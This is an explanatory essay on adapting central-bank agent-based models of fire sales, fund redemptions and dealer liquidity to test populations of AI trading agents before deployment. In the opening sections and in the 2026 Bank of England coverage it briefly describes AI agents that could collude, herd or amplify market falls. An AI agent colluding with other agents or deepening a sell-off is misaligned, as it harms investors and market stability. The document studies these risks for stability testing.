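# Testing populations of AI agents before deployment with agent-based simulation from financial stability work

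## What is being tested, and where the method comes from

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers act and interact to produce an overall outcome. Central banks and academic economists use such models to study financial crises, such as how forced selling spreads losses from one institution to another or how a market runs out of buyers. Companies are beginning to hand tasks such as trading, negotiating and paying to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over several steps rather than only answering questions. Before anyone deploys these agents, the same kind of simulation might show how large numbers of them will behave together.

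Tests of one agent at a time can miss harm that arises from the way agents respond to each other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and each apparently let a program set the price. Once a day the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because the second seller did not own the book and would have to buy a copy before reselling it. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices daily, and his account is preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate a $135 book passes $23 million in a little over seven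 weeks. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93, and a day later the first seller's copy cost $106.23.

A tester who ran either program against a list of fixed rival prices would have found nothing wrong. One program prices a fraction of a per cent below its rival, and the other adds a markup. The spiral comes from the product of the two factors, which neither program contains. This is a mild case because, as Eisen noted, neither program checked whether its own price was reasonable. A simple ceiling would have stopped the climb, but someone has to think of adding one before the programs interact.

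Here, an emergent risk is a harmful outcome for the whole system that testing each agent alone would not reveal. The system is the agent population, meaning all the AI agents acting in one shared environment, whoever built or runs them. In an open market, no single developer controls that population or sees all of it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can fall into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. The paper illustrates miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on the American practice of pulling right for an ambulance and the other on the Indian practice of pulling left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the model without that training.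 The paper also lists seven conditions that make failure more likely: private information, the pattern of connections between agents, selection pressures, feedback between systems that adapt to one another, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that only the group has, and new openings for attack. Connections and feedback are especially important in markets. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and high-speed trading programs made the fall worse, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues classify that crash under connections and feedback, not under miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

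### One step of a simulated market

To build an agent-based model, a programmer gives each simulated decision-maker a starting state, such as its cash and holdings, and a rule for acting. The computer then moves the whole system forward in steps. Arthur Turrell's *Agent-based models*, a 2016 introduction written for the Bank of England's bulletin, describes a model of the corporate bond market with a pool of investors, three types of fund, and one dealer, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell. Every trade passes through the dealer. Value funds buy bonds that look cheap for their risk, momentum funds follow the recent direction of prices, and passive funds track the market.

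One step in such a market might go as follows, using invented figures. The bond price is 100, and bad news has just raised the share of companies that the value funds expect to default. Each agent observes what its rule needs from the price, recent price changes, the news and its own holdings, then decides whether to trade. The value funds want a better return for the extra risk, so they sell £30 million of bonds. The momentum funds do nothing because the price has been flat, and the passive funds also do nothing. The dealer receives the orders and sets a new price. If it cuts the price by 1 per cent for every £10 million of net selling, the new price is 97. Finally, the simulation updates each agent's state. The value funds now hold more cash and fewer bonds, everyone's remaining bonds are worth 3 per cent less, and the investors can see the loss.

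The next step starts from those new states, and the price can keep falling without any further news. The momentum funds see the price falling and sell. Some investors withdraw their money, which forces even the passive funds to sell, and the price drops again. A modeller runs the simulation for many steps and usually repeats it with different random draws to produce a range of possible outcomes.

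Such outcomes are hard to predict by reading the rules. Turrell illustrates this with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling devised around 1970. Two groups share a city, and a household moves to a random new home if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. The city stays mixed when households want at least 25 per cent of their neighbours to be like them, but separates into blocks when they want at least 26 per cent. Part of that jump is arithmetic, because 25 per cent of eight neighbours is two, while reaching 26 per cent takes three. Even so, no household in the model wants a divided city, and interviewing each one would reveal only a mild preference.

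The weak point of agent-based models in economics has always been the rule that sets how each agent behaves. Nobody can look up how a human fund manager will behave in a panic, so the modeller has to choose a rule, and Turrell warns that results can vary dramatically with the choice. AI agents are software, so the modeller can instead put a copy of the agent itself into the simulation. Studies of AI populations therefore use both rule-based agents, which follow a fixed rule written by the modeller, and language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model. Using copies does not fully solve the problem, however. Hammond and colleagues, who recommend agent-based models for studying networks of AI agents, expected a large population of the most advanced agents to cost too much to run. They suggested training smaller models to stand in for them, but the modeller would then have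 to establish that the smaller models behave like the originals.

### Explaining, comparing, forecasting

Economists use these models to explain a mechanism, to compare policies and to forecast, and the burden of proof rises in that order.

An explanation needs only to show that a certain behaviour is enough to produce a certain result. The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, an early and much-cited model, simulates traders who revise how they forecast as they learn. In some runs the price stays close to the asset's underlying value. When the traders revise their strategies rapidly, the price has bursts of volatility and frequent extreme moves, as in real markets. This establishes rapid learning as a possible cause of those patterns, but not as the cause of any particular crash.

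A model used to compare policies has to rank them correctly, even if its absolute numbers are off. *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, a survey by Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025), describes a 2011 study by Kerbl, of the Austrian central bank. Kerbl tested several regulations on one simulated market of investors trading with borrowed money. A ban on short selling (bets on a falling price) reduced volatility but made extreme losses more likely. A transaction tax made crashes rarer but raised volatility. Only a mandatory limit on risk improved both volatility and liquidity. The rules also changed one another's effects, and testing combinations of them on a real market would be slow and expensive.

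Forecasting is the most demanding use of agent-based models because the numbers themselves have to be right. Turrell thought in 2016 that such models in economics were better at finding what might happen than at predicting exactly what would. That judgement now needs some qualification, because Borsos and colleagues cite a model of the Austrian economy that is competitive with standard forecasting methods on data not used to build it, and an extended version for the euro area that generally outperforms them. But both models drew on long statistical records, which don't exist for a population of AI agents that has not yet been deployed.

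A decision to deploy can involve using a simulation to explain a mechanism, such as how trading agents could set off a sell-off, or to compare policies, such as two different limits on the agents' positions. It can also involve a forecast, such as that a given population will not cause a crash.

### From single firms to the whole system

Central banks first used this kind of simulation on payment systems, in the early 2000s. The financial crisis of 2007–09 turned their attention to financial stability. In November 2010 Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, warned against "relying on a single tool, methodology or paradigm" and said agent-based modelling deserved attention. *Making a breach*, Plassard's history of the method at the Bank of England, dates the European Central Bank's first such model to 2013. The Bank of England had built one in 2008 but did not follow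 it up. Its staff built three more between 2016 and 2018.

Plassard traces the British revival largely to a change in the Bank's responsibilities. Before the crisis a separate body, the Financial Services Authority, supervised banks and insurers, and it assessed each firm's risks as if the firm acted independently of others. Its head, Adair Turner, conceded in 2009 that it had paid too little attention to risks across the system, and that neither it nor the Bank had taken responsibility for them. A supervisor looking at one bank alone would approve of it selling risky assets in a downturn, because the sale makes that bank safer. But if all banks sell at once, prices fall further and every one of them may end up weaker.

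Parliament's 2012 reform put two kinds of financial oversight inside the Bank of England. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises individual firms, which economists call microprudential work, and the Financial Policy Committee watches for risks to the whole system, which is macroprudential work. Testing an AI agent by itself resembles the first kind, but emergent risk falls under the second. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues criticized developers for still building and testing AI systems in isolation.

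How far central banks rely on agent-based models is a matter of some dispute. Plassard, writing around 2020, found them still marginal at the Bank of England. Borsos and colleagues, five years later, cite work from 24 central banks, but they count most network models and system-wide stress tests as agent-based, and all six of them have posts at central banks. The publicly documented policy uses are firmer ground:

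- Hungary's central bank has a housing model that represents the country's four million households one for one. It has used the model to study limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home, as well as the effects of higher utility bills, building costs and interest rates. A separate model of contagion between banks has fed the stress tests in its published stability reports since 2016.
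- The Bank of Canada became the first central bank to give agent-based models a formal place in its modelling strategy. It classes them as specialty models, for economic structures too complex for its core model, and found one of them especially informative during the COVID-19 lockdowns.
- The Bank of England used its housing model, alongside other evidence, to assess risks from buy-to-let lending.

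In each case the model informed a judgement about households, firms or banks already in the market. None was used to decide whether to admit a new kind of participant. The closest precedent may be one Turrell mentions, in which the NASDAQ stock exchange used an agent-based model to design rules without loopholes that its users could abuse.

### Why the question is live in 2026

Early in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that the Bank was "pursuing work on simulation methods" with counterparts abroad to learn when AI trading agents would herd, or buy or sell together, and so deepen a market fall. She reported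 no results. She also wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the financial system, though the risk could grow quickly.

Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, her speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, and she thought it unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything such agents do. She argued that, for financial stability, authorities now had to ask whether the system could observe and contain the resulting behaviour, as well as whether firms could use their models well. The Bank was running experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and she pointed to Project Logos, a simulated market with language-model agents.

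The concern persisted into the autumn. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, that such agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee's November assessment considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information. There is little direct evidence for or against these worries. In June, Breeden thought that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research. This lack of experience is the main reason to simulate, but it also makes a simulation hard to check.

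Suppose a developer or regulator has a candidate agent, some idea of the other agents it will meet, and a model of their market. Can running the agents together reveal harmful joint behaviour that tests of single agents miss, and do so reliably enough to change the decision to deploy? A simulated crash alone would not show that it can. The simulated market has to react to selling roughly as the real one does, and the simulated agents have to act as the deployed ones will, including after those have learned from each other or received an update. A false alarm keeps useful agents out of a market, while a simulation that shows no harm can persuade people to let in agents that behave quite differently once real money is involved.

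## How a fire sale spreads through a simulated market

During the crisis of 2007–09, the prices of mortgage-backed securities (bonds paid out of pools of home loans) fell. Lenders made margin calls, demanding more cash or collateral from borrowers whose investments had lost value. Hedge funds sold securities to meet the calls, which pushed prices down further. *System-Wide Financial Stress Testing with Heterogeneous Institutions* (Kleinnijenhuis, Nahai-Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes how trouble in a fairly remote part of finance spread this way until people doubted whether the banks that held the same securities were solvent.

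This is a fire sale: forced selling that pushes prices down and so causes losses for others who hold the same asset. To simulate one, a modeller needs to know what each institution holds, how much it sells after a loss, and how far a given amount of selling moves the price. The program then runs a loop:

1. The price of an asset falls.
2. Everyone who holds the asset takes a loss. Their debts stay the same, so the whole loss comes out of equity, which is an institution's own capital.
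3. Leverage, or assets divided by equity, rises, because equity shrinks by a larger proportion than assets do. At some institutions it passes a limit that a regulator, a lender or the institution itself has set.
4. Those institutions sell assets and use the cash to repay debt.
5. The selling lowers the price. How far depends on market depth, the amount of selling needed to lower the price by 1 per cent.
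6. Everyone who still holds the asset takes another loss, including institutions that have sold nothing, and the program goes back to step 3.

The loop ends when a round produces no new sales, or sales too small to matter.

### How much a bank has to sell

Suppose a bank wants to keep its leverage at a fixed target. It has assets A and equity E, so its leverage is L = A/E. It then loses an amount x, which leaves assets of A − x and equity of E − x. To get back to L, it has to cut its assets to L(E − x). Selling assets and repaying debt with the proceeds leaves equity unchanged, so the bank needs to sell

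(A − x) − L(E − x) = (L − 1)x,

since A = LE. A bank with leverage of 10 sells 9 for every 1 it loses, and a bank with leverage of 30 sells 29.

In *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2014), a bank that takes a loss sells assets to return to its original ratio of assets to equity. For example, a bank with assets of 10 and equity of 2 that loses 1 has to sell 4 of its remaining 9 in assets.

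### Ten banks and one asset

Ten banks each hold 100 of the same asset, funded by 90 of debt and 10 of equity, and each wants to keep its leverage at 10. The price falls by 2 per cent. Each bank loses 2, which leaves it with assets of 98, equity of 8 and leverage of 12.25. To return to leverage of 10, it sells 18 of the asset. If 200 of sales lower the price by 1 per cent, the banks' combined sales of 180 lower it by another 0.9 per cent.

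That second fall is 0.45 times the first. If each later fall is also 0.45 times the one before, the total is

2% × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 2% / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 3.6%.

Halving the market depth, so that 100 of sales lower the price by 1 per cent, doubles the ratio to 0.9 and raises the total fall to 2% / (1 − 0.9) = 20%. That fall would cost each bank 20, twice its equity, even though the first shock, the banks and their selling rule are unchanged. At a depth of 90 the ratio reaches 1 and the sum has no limit.

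A test of one bank would show almost none of this. A bank alone in the deeper market would still sell 18, but the sale would lower the price by only 0.09 per cent, for a total fall of about 2.1 per cent.

The formula is a linearisation: it treats every round as a scaled-down copy of the one before. In particular, it assumes that each bank still holds 100 after every sale. In fact each bank holds only 80 after the first one, so the next price fall costs it less and it has less to sell. Running the loop with shrinking holdings gives different totals:

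| Sales that lower the price by 1% | Second fall as a multiple of the first | Total fall, linearised | Total fall, holdings shrinking | Equity left per bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.45 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 20% | 6.6% | 4.9 |
| 50 | 1.8 | no finite total | 18.3% | 1.0 |

The linearised total is nearly right when the ratio is low but far too high when the ratio is close to 1. At a depth of 100, the banks lose about half their equity but survive. The ratio is still useful as a warning because it shows whether the second round of selling will be smaller or larger than the first.

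Both calculations leave out several effects. Sellers usually get less than the price at which they started selling, which adds to their losses. Market depth can shrink during a panic, and a bank that runs out of equity may have to sell everything. But bargain hunters may step in and stop the fall.

### Selling at once or waiting for a limit

Greenwood and colleagues applied continuous leverage targeting to 90 European banks, using data from the regulators' 2011 stress tests. They assumed that the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half their value, and that €10 billion of sales would lower the price of any asset by 0.1 per cent. The write-off cost the banks 40.1 per cent of their combined equity, and one round of selling then cost them another 245 per cent. The banks didn't have that much equity to lose, so the figure makes more sense as a sign of collapse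 than as an estimate of losses.

The loss from selling also depends heavily on what the banks can sell. When Greenwood and colleagues let them sell only government bonds, it dropped to 23 per cent of equity. When the banks could also sell property loans, mortgages and corporate loans, it rose to 411 per cent. Selling only a few kinds of asset pushes their prices down further, but it doesn't lower the prices of the banks' other assets.

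A bank's contribution to the damage in this model is the product of its size, its leverage, its exposure to the first shock, and how widely other banks hold the illiquid assets it sells. HSBC, the largest of the 90 banks, was not among the ten biggest contributors, while the much smaller Bankia came sixth. Some apparent remedies increased the damage. Merging the 20 most exposed banks with six that held none of the troubled bonds increased the loss by 20 per cent of the sector's equity, because the merged bank would sell assets that the six would have kept.

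Bank share returns provide some outside evidence for the model. Among 49 listed banks, those it rated as more vulnerable to other banks' selling had worse returns from the start of 2010 to July 2011, but the rating alone explained only 9 per cent of the variation in returns.

Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, object to the rule that banks sell assets to hold their leverage steady. The evidence for this behavior comes from quarterly accounts, and Cont and Schaanning see no clear reason for a bank to return to its leverage target during a crisis, when selling is expensive. In their model, a bank sells only when its leverage passes 33, the limit they take from the Basel 3 banking rules, and then sells enough to get a little below it.

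Suppose the ten banks have no leverage target, only a leverage limit of 15. A 2 per cent price fall raises their leverage to 12.25, so no bank sells and the loop never starts. A 4 per cent fall raises it to 16, and each bank sells assets worth 6 to get back to 15, compared with 36 under leverage targeting.

Cont and Schaanning also used data on 90 European banks, but they let banks quickly sell only bonds and similar securities, and gave each asset its own market depth. In a scenario where Spanish property loans lost value, losses below 1 per cent set off no fire sales, but above about 3 per cent the damage from fire sales grew by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. Across their stress scenarios, fire sales could account for more than 35 per cent of total losses and use up 20 to 40 per cent of the banks' equity.

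Fire sales can also cause large losses at banks with little direct exposure to the initial shock. HSBC had less than €0.5 billion in Spanish property loans, so a 5.5 per cent loss on them would cost it about €25 million directly. In the simulation it lost another €2.73 billion because Spanish banks sold securities that HSBC also held. Up to ten banks had enough capital to pass a test of their own direct losses but failed once the simulation included a round of fire sales. A harsher single-bank test would not have identified the right banks. Cont and Schaanning scaled up the initial shock until the total loss matched the total with fire sales, and the losses were still distributed differently across banks.

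They then ran leverage targeting on their own data. It produced losses of more than 30 per cent of bank equity at every shock size and market depth they tried, and the size of the first shock hardly changed the losses. The two rules gave matching results when the shock was so bad that every bank failed, but for moderate shocks their estimates of a bank's losses could differ by several orders of magnitude.

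For small and moderate shocks the threshold rule looks more believable, and Greenwood and colleagues consider their model most useful when hard limits constrain all banks. Later work also points to large but less extreme losses. *Simulation of Systemic Risk as a Consequence of Fire Sales* (Pekárek, 2022) combined parts of Cont and Schaanning's model with parts of another network model and started from the results of the EU's 2018 stress test. Fire sales raised total losses by 69 per cent, so they accounted for about two-fifths of the final total.

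### Partly overlapping portfolios

The ten banks all hold the same single asset, but real banks' portfolios overlap only in part. One bank may share some assets with a second bank, which shares different assets with a third. In Cont and Schaanning's data, many pairs of banks had no securities in common, yet a fire sale could pass from any bank to any other within two rounds.

Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012) studied this pattern in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, using 10,000 simulated banks and 10,000 assets, linked at random. Each bank had leverage of 20 and did nothing until it became insolvent, then sold everything. Selling a tenth of the total holdings of an asset lowered its price by 10 per cent. In each of 1,000 runs, Caccioli and colleagues cut the price of one random asset by 35 per cent and counted the cascade as large if more than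 5 per cent of the banks failed.

Large cascades occurred only at intermediate levels of diversification. When banks held very few assets each, their portfolios hardly overlapped and the damage stayed local, while banks that held many could survive any single price fall. In between, banks were fragile enough to fail and connected enough to make others fail. Near the upper end of that range, cascades were rare, but when one happened, almost every bank failed. Someone who ran such a simulation a few dozen times could easily see no cascade and conclude that the system was safe.

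No large cascades occurred when leverage was below about 12. The existence of a threshold is more informative than its value, which depends on the simulated price impact and the random links between banks and assets. The value is therefore no guide to a safe leverage limit for real banks.

Caccioli and colleagues also calculated when a cascade can spread, without simulating each one. They made a matrix of the probability that each bank's failure would cause each other bank to fail. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is roughly the number of new failures that each failure causes as the cascade spreads. Like the reproduction number of a disease, a value above 1 means the cascade can keep growing. The ratio of 0.45 has the same role in the ten-bank example. But the calculation ignores banks that would survive either of two failures alone but not both, so a result below 1 does not prove that the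 system is stable.

These simulated banks sold only once they were insolvent. A later version of the model let them sell earlier to restore a leverage target, as a careful risk manager might. The review *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) reports that this made the system less stable than when the banks stayed passive, and that the system became less stable the harder the banks tried to hit their targets.

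### Several kinds of institution at once

A model that contains only banks leaves out many of the sellers. Finadium, a trade publication, describes a model from the Bank of England and University College London in which banks and some insurers sell because of regulatory limits, while investment funds sell to pay investors who want their money back. The researchers found that models can severely underestimate losses if they ignore the assets these sectors hold in common. Similarly, tests of one sector at a time often miss the interactions that amplify stress, according to *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 by the Banque de France and the Bank of England.

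In *Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions*, Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues (2020) built a general framework for such models out of institutions, contracts, markets, constraints and behaviour. They used it to test the European financial system and found that the same bank-level test results could occur in either a stable or an unstable system, depending on how strongly the system amplified shocks.

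They also found that the outcome depends heavily on whether banks will use their capital buffers, the capital they hold above the required minimum, to absorb losses. If a bank refuses to use its buffer, the buffer works like a stricter limit, because the bank starts selling as soon as it loses money. Farmer and colleagues warned that regulators who set buffers without a system-wide test could make them far too small.

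The routes by which losses spread can also reinforce each other. Caccioli's review describes a study of Austrian banks in which losses could spread through unpaid loans between banks or through shared assets. Neither route caused large cascades by itself, so testing them separately would have missed that the two together could make the system unstable when the banks' other assets were similar enough.

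In *An agent-based model for financial vulnerability*, Bookstaber, Paddrik and Tivnan (2018) tracked both assets and funding, following cash from lenders through dealers to the institutions that trade with it. In such a model, an institution may have to sell because its lenders pull out, even if its own investments have held their value. Bookstaber and colleagues concluded that the severity of a crisis depends more on the reaction to the first losses than on the losses themselves.

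Their model is better evidence for how a fire sale can spread than for how large the effect is. Bisbee and Bookstaber (2014) state in the supplement to *An Agent-based Model for Financial Vulnerability* that an earlier version used fictional data. Cont and Schaanning's work on European banks supports the same conclusion with real balance sheets. They got very different losses from the same banks and the same shock by changing only the selling rule.

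### From banks to AI agents

Selling an asset lowers its price, which hurts everyone who holds it, and losses spread between holders through overlapping portfolios. These parts of the loop apply to AI agents as they do to banks.

After a loss, a bank with a leverage target must sell an amount, (L − 1)x, that follows from its debts. The same formula applies to an AI agent that trades with borrowed money under the same kind of target, whatever model makes its decisions. An agent that trades only its owner's cash has leverage of 1, so the formula gives a forced sale of zero. It may still sell, perhaps because its owner told it to cut losses at a certain point or because it takes a falling price as bad news, but the amount can't be calculated from its balance sheet.

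A tester can measure that response and use it instead of the formula. If N agents each sell an amount s when the price falls by 1 per cent, and the market depth is D, each fall will be Ns/D times the last one. For the ten banks, s is 9 and D is 200, so the ratio is again 0.45. Agents that buy when the price falls have a negative s and help steady the market.

Measuring s once would not be enough, because an agent with a threshold may sell nothing after a 1 per cent fall and a great deal after a 4 per cent fall. A test with only small shocks could miss the danger. An agent may also sell more when it sees others selling, which would show up only if the agents run together. A mixed population may be safer than a uniform one. Borsos and colleagues cite a model in which banks could switch between leverage targeting and another strategy, and its cycles were smaller than when every bank targeted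 leverage. Agents built on the same AI model could start selling together before any of them has made a loss.

Faster selling also moves prices further. Cont and Schaanning gave their banks 20 trading days to sell. In their formula, market depth grows with the square root of the time available, so the same sales in a single day would move prices about 4.5 times as far. AI agents could sell within minutes, and a simulation that took its market depth from a model of banks would then greatly underestimate the fall in prices.

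## How liquidity disappears: fund redemptions, dealers and order books

In the ten-bank example, market depth was fixed, so 200 of sales always lowered the price by 1 per cent. In a real market, depth depends on whether other people are willing to buy, and they may stop buying just when many holders want to sell. A market is liquid if someone can sell a large amount quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity can disappear over weeks as investors pull money out of funds, over days as dealers reach the limit of how many bonds they can hold, or within seconds as trading programs cancel their orders.

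### Investors withdraw from bond funds

An open-ended fund lets investors withdraw money at short notice, often on any day, even though its bonds may be slow to sell. Withdrawals, called redemptions, can therefore force the fund to sell bonds. The sales lower bond prices, which reduces returns for the remaining investors, and some of them withdraw too. This loop needs no borrowing, unlike a fire sale driven by leverage targets. The investors who leave first get the best price, as Braun-Munzinger, Liu and Turrell point out in *Forming strong bonds*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog.

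The post describes the bond market that Turrell used as an example in his introduction to agent-based models. In the full version, Braun-Munzinger, Liu and Turrell (2016), in *An agent-based model of dynamics in corporate bond trading*, simulated 1,000 funds, roughly the number that invested in US corporate bonds. Each simulated trading day has three parts:

1. Each value or momentum fund decides what share of its money it wants in bonds. This is the return it expects, divided by the product of its aversion to risk and the variance of bond returns. It moves towards that share over 10 to 20 days. Passive funds trade only when investors add or withdraw money.
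2. The dealer adds up the funds' orders, plus some random trading by everyone else, and changes the price. The change in the logarithm of the price is (λ + vV) × net buying, where V is recent volatility and λ and v are constants.
3. Investors move money in or out according to past returns. A fund that faces withdrawals pays them out of cash and bond sales, in proportion to its holdings of each.

The vV term makes market depth shrink in a crisis. V is high after a turbulent period, so a sale of the same size lowers the price more than it would in a calm market.

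The funds differ in how they react to a bond's yield, the annual return from holding it until it is repaid. Yields rise when prices fall. A value fund expects the yield to return to its normal level, while a momentum fund expects it to keep moving away from its average over the past 100 days. With the constants Braun-Munzinger and colleagues chose, a sudden one-point rise in yield raises a value fund's expected return by about one point, so it buys, and lowers a momentum fund's by about 0.65 points, so it sells.

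The model bases investors' behaviour on data from real funds. A 1 per cent fall in the bond index is associated with withdrawals of 0.25 per cent of the funds' money. Investors withdraw another 1.128 per cent from a fund that does 1 percentage point worse than average, but add only 0.621 per cent to one that does 1 point better. If the market falls 4 per cent in a month and a fund does a point worse than its rivals, its investors withdraw about 2.1 per cent. Other inputs are less certain. Braun-Munzinger and colleagues had no data on how many funds follow momentum, so they assumed that 40 per cent do and that another 40 per cent are value funds. The remaining 20 per cent are passive funds, which matches their real share. They set five further constants so that simulated prices resembled those of US investment-grade bonds after 2010, a fairly calm period.

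They then raised funds' expected default losses from 0.04 to 0.35 per cent of bonds' value a year, about the size of the change between 2007 and 2008. Value funds sold first and momentum funds followed, which pushed the yield above its new normal level. Value funds then bought, momentum funds joined them, and the yield fell below that level. Without momentum trading, the yield did not overshoot. Making investors three times as sensitive to the market's returns raised the peak in yields by only about a tenth, so withdrawals mattered less than the first-mover advantage would suggest.

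Withdrawals look more dangerous in the model that Berndt, Boogers and colleagues (2017) describe in *Using Agent-Based Modeling to Assess Liquidity Mismatch in Open-End Bond Funds*. They increased the share of the US bond market that mutual funds own and made investors demand one percentage point more return. The market withstood this until the funds' share passed a certain point, after which withdrawals and forced sales reinforced each other. The two findings are compatible because Braun-Munzinger and colleagues kept the size of the fund sector fixed.

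### Slower withdrawals and more passive funds

Braun-Munzinger and colleagues used their simulated market to test a limit on redemptions. Each fund spread its payments to investors, and the bond sales behind them, over 20 trading days instead of paying at once. This changed nothing in normal conditions and helped only slightly after a shock with ordinary investor behaviour. It cut the peak rise in yields by more than 10 per cent only when the shock was large and investors were three times as sensitive as usual. According to the blog post, investors were about twice as sensitive during the 2007–09 crisis as they were later. Each extra day of delay helped less than the one before.

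The simulated investors look only at past returns, so they cannot rush to withdraw in anticipation of others leaving or the fund slowing its payments. The experiment therefore measures how a limit affects the timing of sales, but not whether the limit itself frightens investors.

In the same market, a larger share of passive funds, which ignore news and prices, reduced the typical overshoot after bad news about defaults. But when the shock was a sudden withdrawal of 5 per cent of the funds' money, a larger passive share could make the typical rise in yields worse. It also made the most extreme outcomes worse, because fewer active funds remained to buy when bonds became cheap. *An agent-based model of corporate bond trading* (Liu, Turrell and Braun-Munzinger, 2018), the published version of the study, calls this an "unexpected result".

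A tester who looked only at the median run after bad news would have concluded that passive funds were good for stability. The danger showed up in the 95th percentile of 250 runs. The result also means a group of AI agents could weaken a market without panic selling, if they replaced traders who would have bought.

### Dealers run out of room

The dealer in that US model never refuses to trade, though it may cut the price a long way before it buys. Real dealers have limited capital. In 2019, Bank of England staff built a second model, of the UK investment-grade bond market, in which the dealer can run out of capacity to buy.

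This model has far fewer agents, most of them standing for a whole sector or a large part of one, and each reacts to a particular constraint:

- Open-ended funds sell to meet withdrawals. A 1 per cent loss at a corporate bond fund leads investors to take out 0.6 per cent of its assets.
- Life insurers aim to hold 140 per cent of the capital that regulators require. If they fall below that, they sell their riskier assets within a day.
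- Pension funds move slowly. Those with financially strong sponsors take a month to rebalance when their mix of assets drifts too far from its target, and this usually means buying bonds that have fallen in price.
- A hedge fund borrows from the dealer to buy bonds that look cheap.
- The dealer, which represents 16 global firms, buys whatever is left.

The dealer's spare room is its equity times the leverage it is willing to run, minus the assets it already has. The 16 firms had about £467 billion of equity and £8,760 billion of assets. If they were willing to run leverage of 20, an invented figure, they would have room for another £580 billion of assets. A loss of £20 billion would cut that room by £380 billion, 19 times the loss, to £200 billion. In the model, stress in the wider market also lowers the leverage the dealer is willing to run, and only about 3 per cent of the spare room goes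 to trading corporate bonds.

The dealer sets a discount that covers the cost of holding the bonds until it can resell them. Suppose it can resell £100 million a day without moving the price. It would need 10 days to resell £1 billion of bonds and 20 days to resell £2 billion, so doubling the sale at least doubles the percentage discount. If the dealer expects slow buyers such as pension funds to buy another £100 million a day, the expected wait halves, and it sets a smaller discount even before they start buying.

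The Bank's staff measured how much these reactions added to an initial rise in bond yields of 60 basis points, or 0.6 percentage points. Forced selling added 26 basis points when the initial rise came from fear of defaults. It added 38 when general interest rates rose, because funds also lost money on government bonds and faced larger withdrawals. It added only 13 when the cause was worry about liquidity, partly because the regulations let insurers disregard more of that kind of loss.

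In the simulation, the dealer's bond desk reaches its capacity when fears about default or liquidity cause an initial rise of about 70 to 80 basis points in the gap between corporate and government bond yields. The largest weekly rise on record, in September 2008, was 74 basis points. By moving capital from its other businesses, the dealer can cope with initial rises of up to about 100 basis points. Beyond that, the simulated market "breaks" because the dealer can take no more bonds, and the model no longer gives a reliable price.

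The estimate of the breaking point is less certain than the estimate of the added yield. In the main version of the model, the bond desk reached its limit when interest rates rose by 130 basis points. When the staff changed their assumption about how much stress such a rise brings, the limit fell to 90 basis points, while the extra yield after a 60-point shock hardly changed. The model also stops after one round of selling, so it leaves out further losses from the fire-sale loop.

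The staff compared different trader behaviours but did not test regulations. Without the hedge fund, forced selling added 14 per cent more to yields after a default shock, and the bond desk ran out of capacity sooner. When insurers took a month to react to lost capital instead of a day, a liquidity shock did much more damage. Some insurers had been buying bonds as the funds sold, and with the delay their purchases came too late to offset the sales directly.

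### Orders vanish within seconds

Shares, futures and some currencies trade mainly through an electronic order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a certain amount at a certain price, and it waits in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best waiting offers. Market depth is the total of the waiting limit orders, so it can fall as fast as programs can cancel them.

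Suppose buyers have placed orders for 100 units at a price of 99.9, another 100 at 99.8, and so on down. A market order to sell 250 units pushes the price to 99.7. If the buyers first cancel three-quarters of their orders at each price, the same sale pushes it to 99.0.

US stock-index futures crashed on 6 May 2010. According to the US regulators' report, a fund company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of these futures at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, first bought some of the contracts, then sold aggressively. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds.

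The crash partly motivated Bookstaber and Paddrik's *An Agent-based Model for Crisis Liquidity Dynamics* (2015), though they did not try to reproduce that day. One simulation has five dealers, 25 patient investors and 250 impatient traders who want to trade immediately. The patient investors offer to buy more the further the price falls below its starting value, but they act less often. Each dealer has a limit on its holdings and shrinks its buy orders as it approaches the limit. At three-quarters of the limit, its buy orders are a quarter of their normal size.

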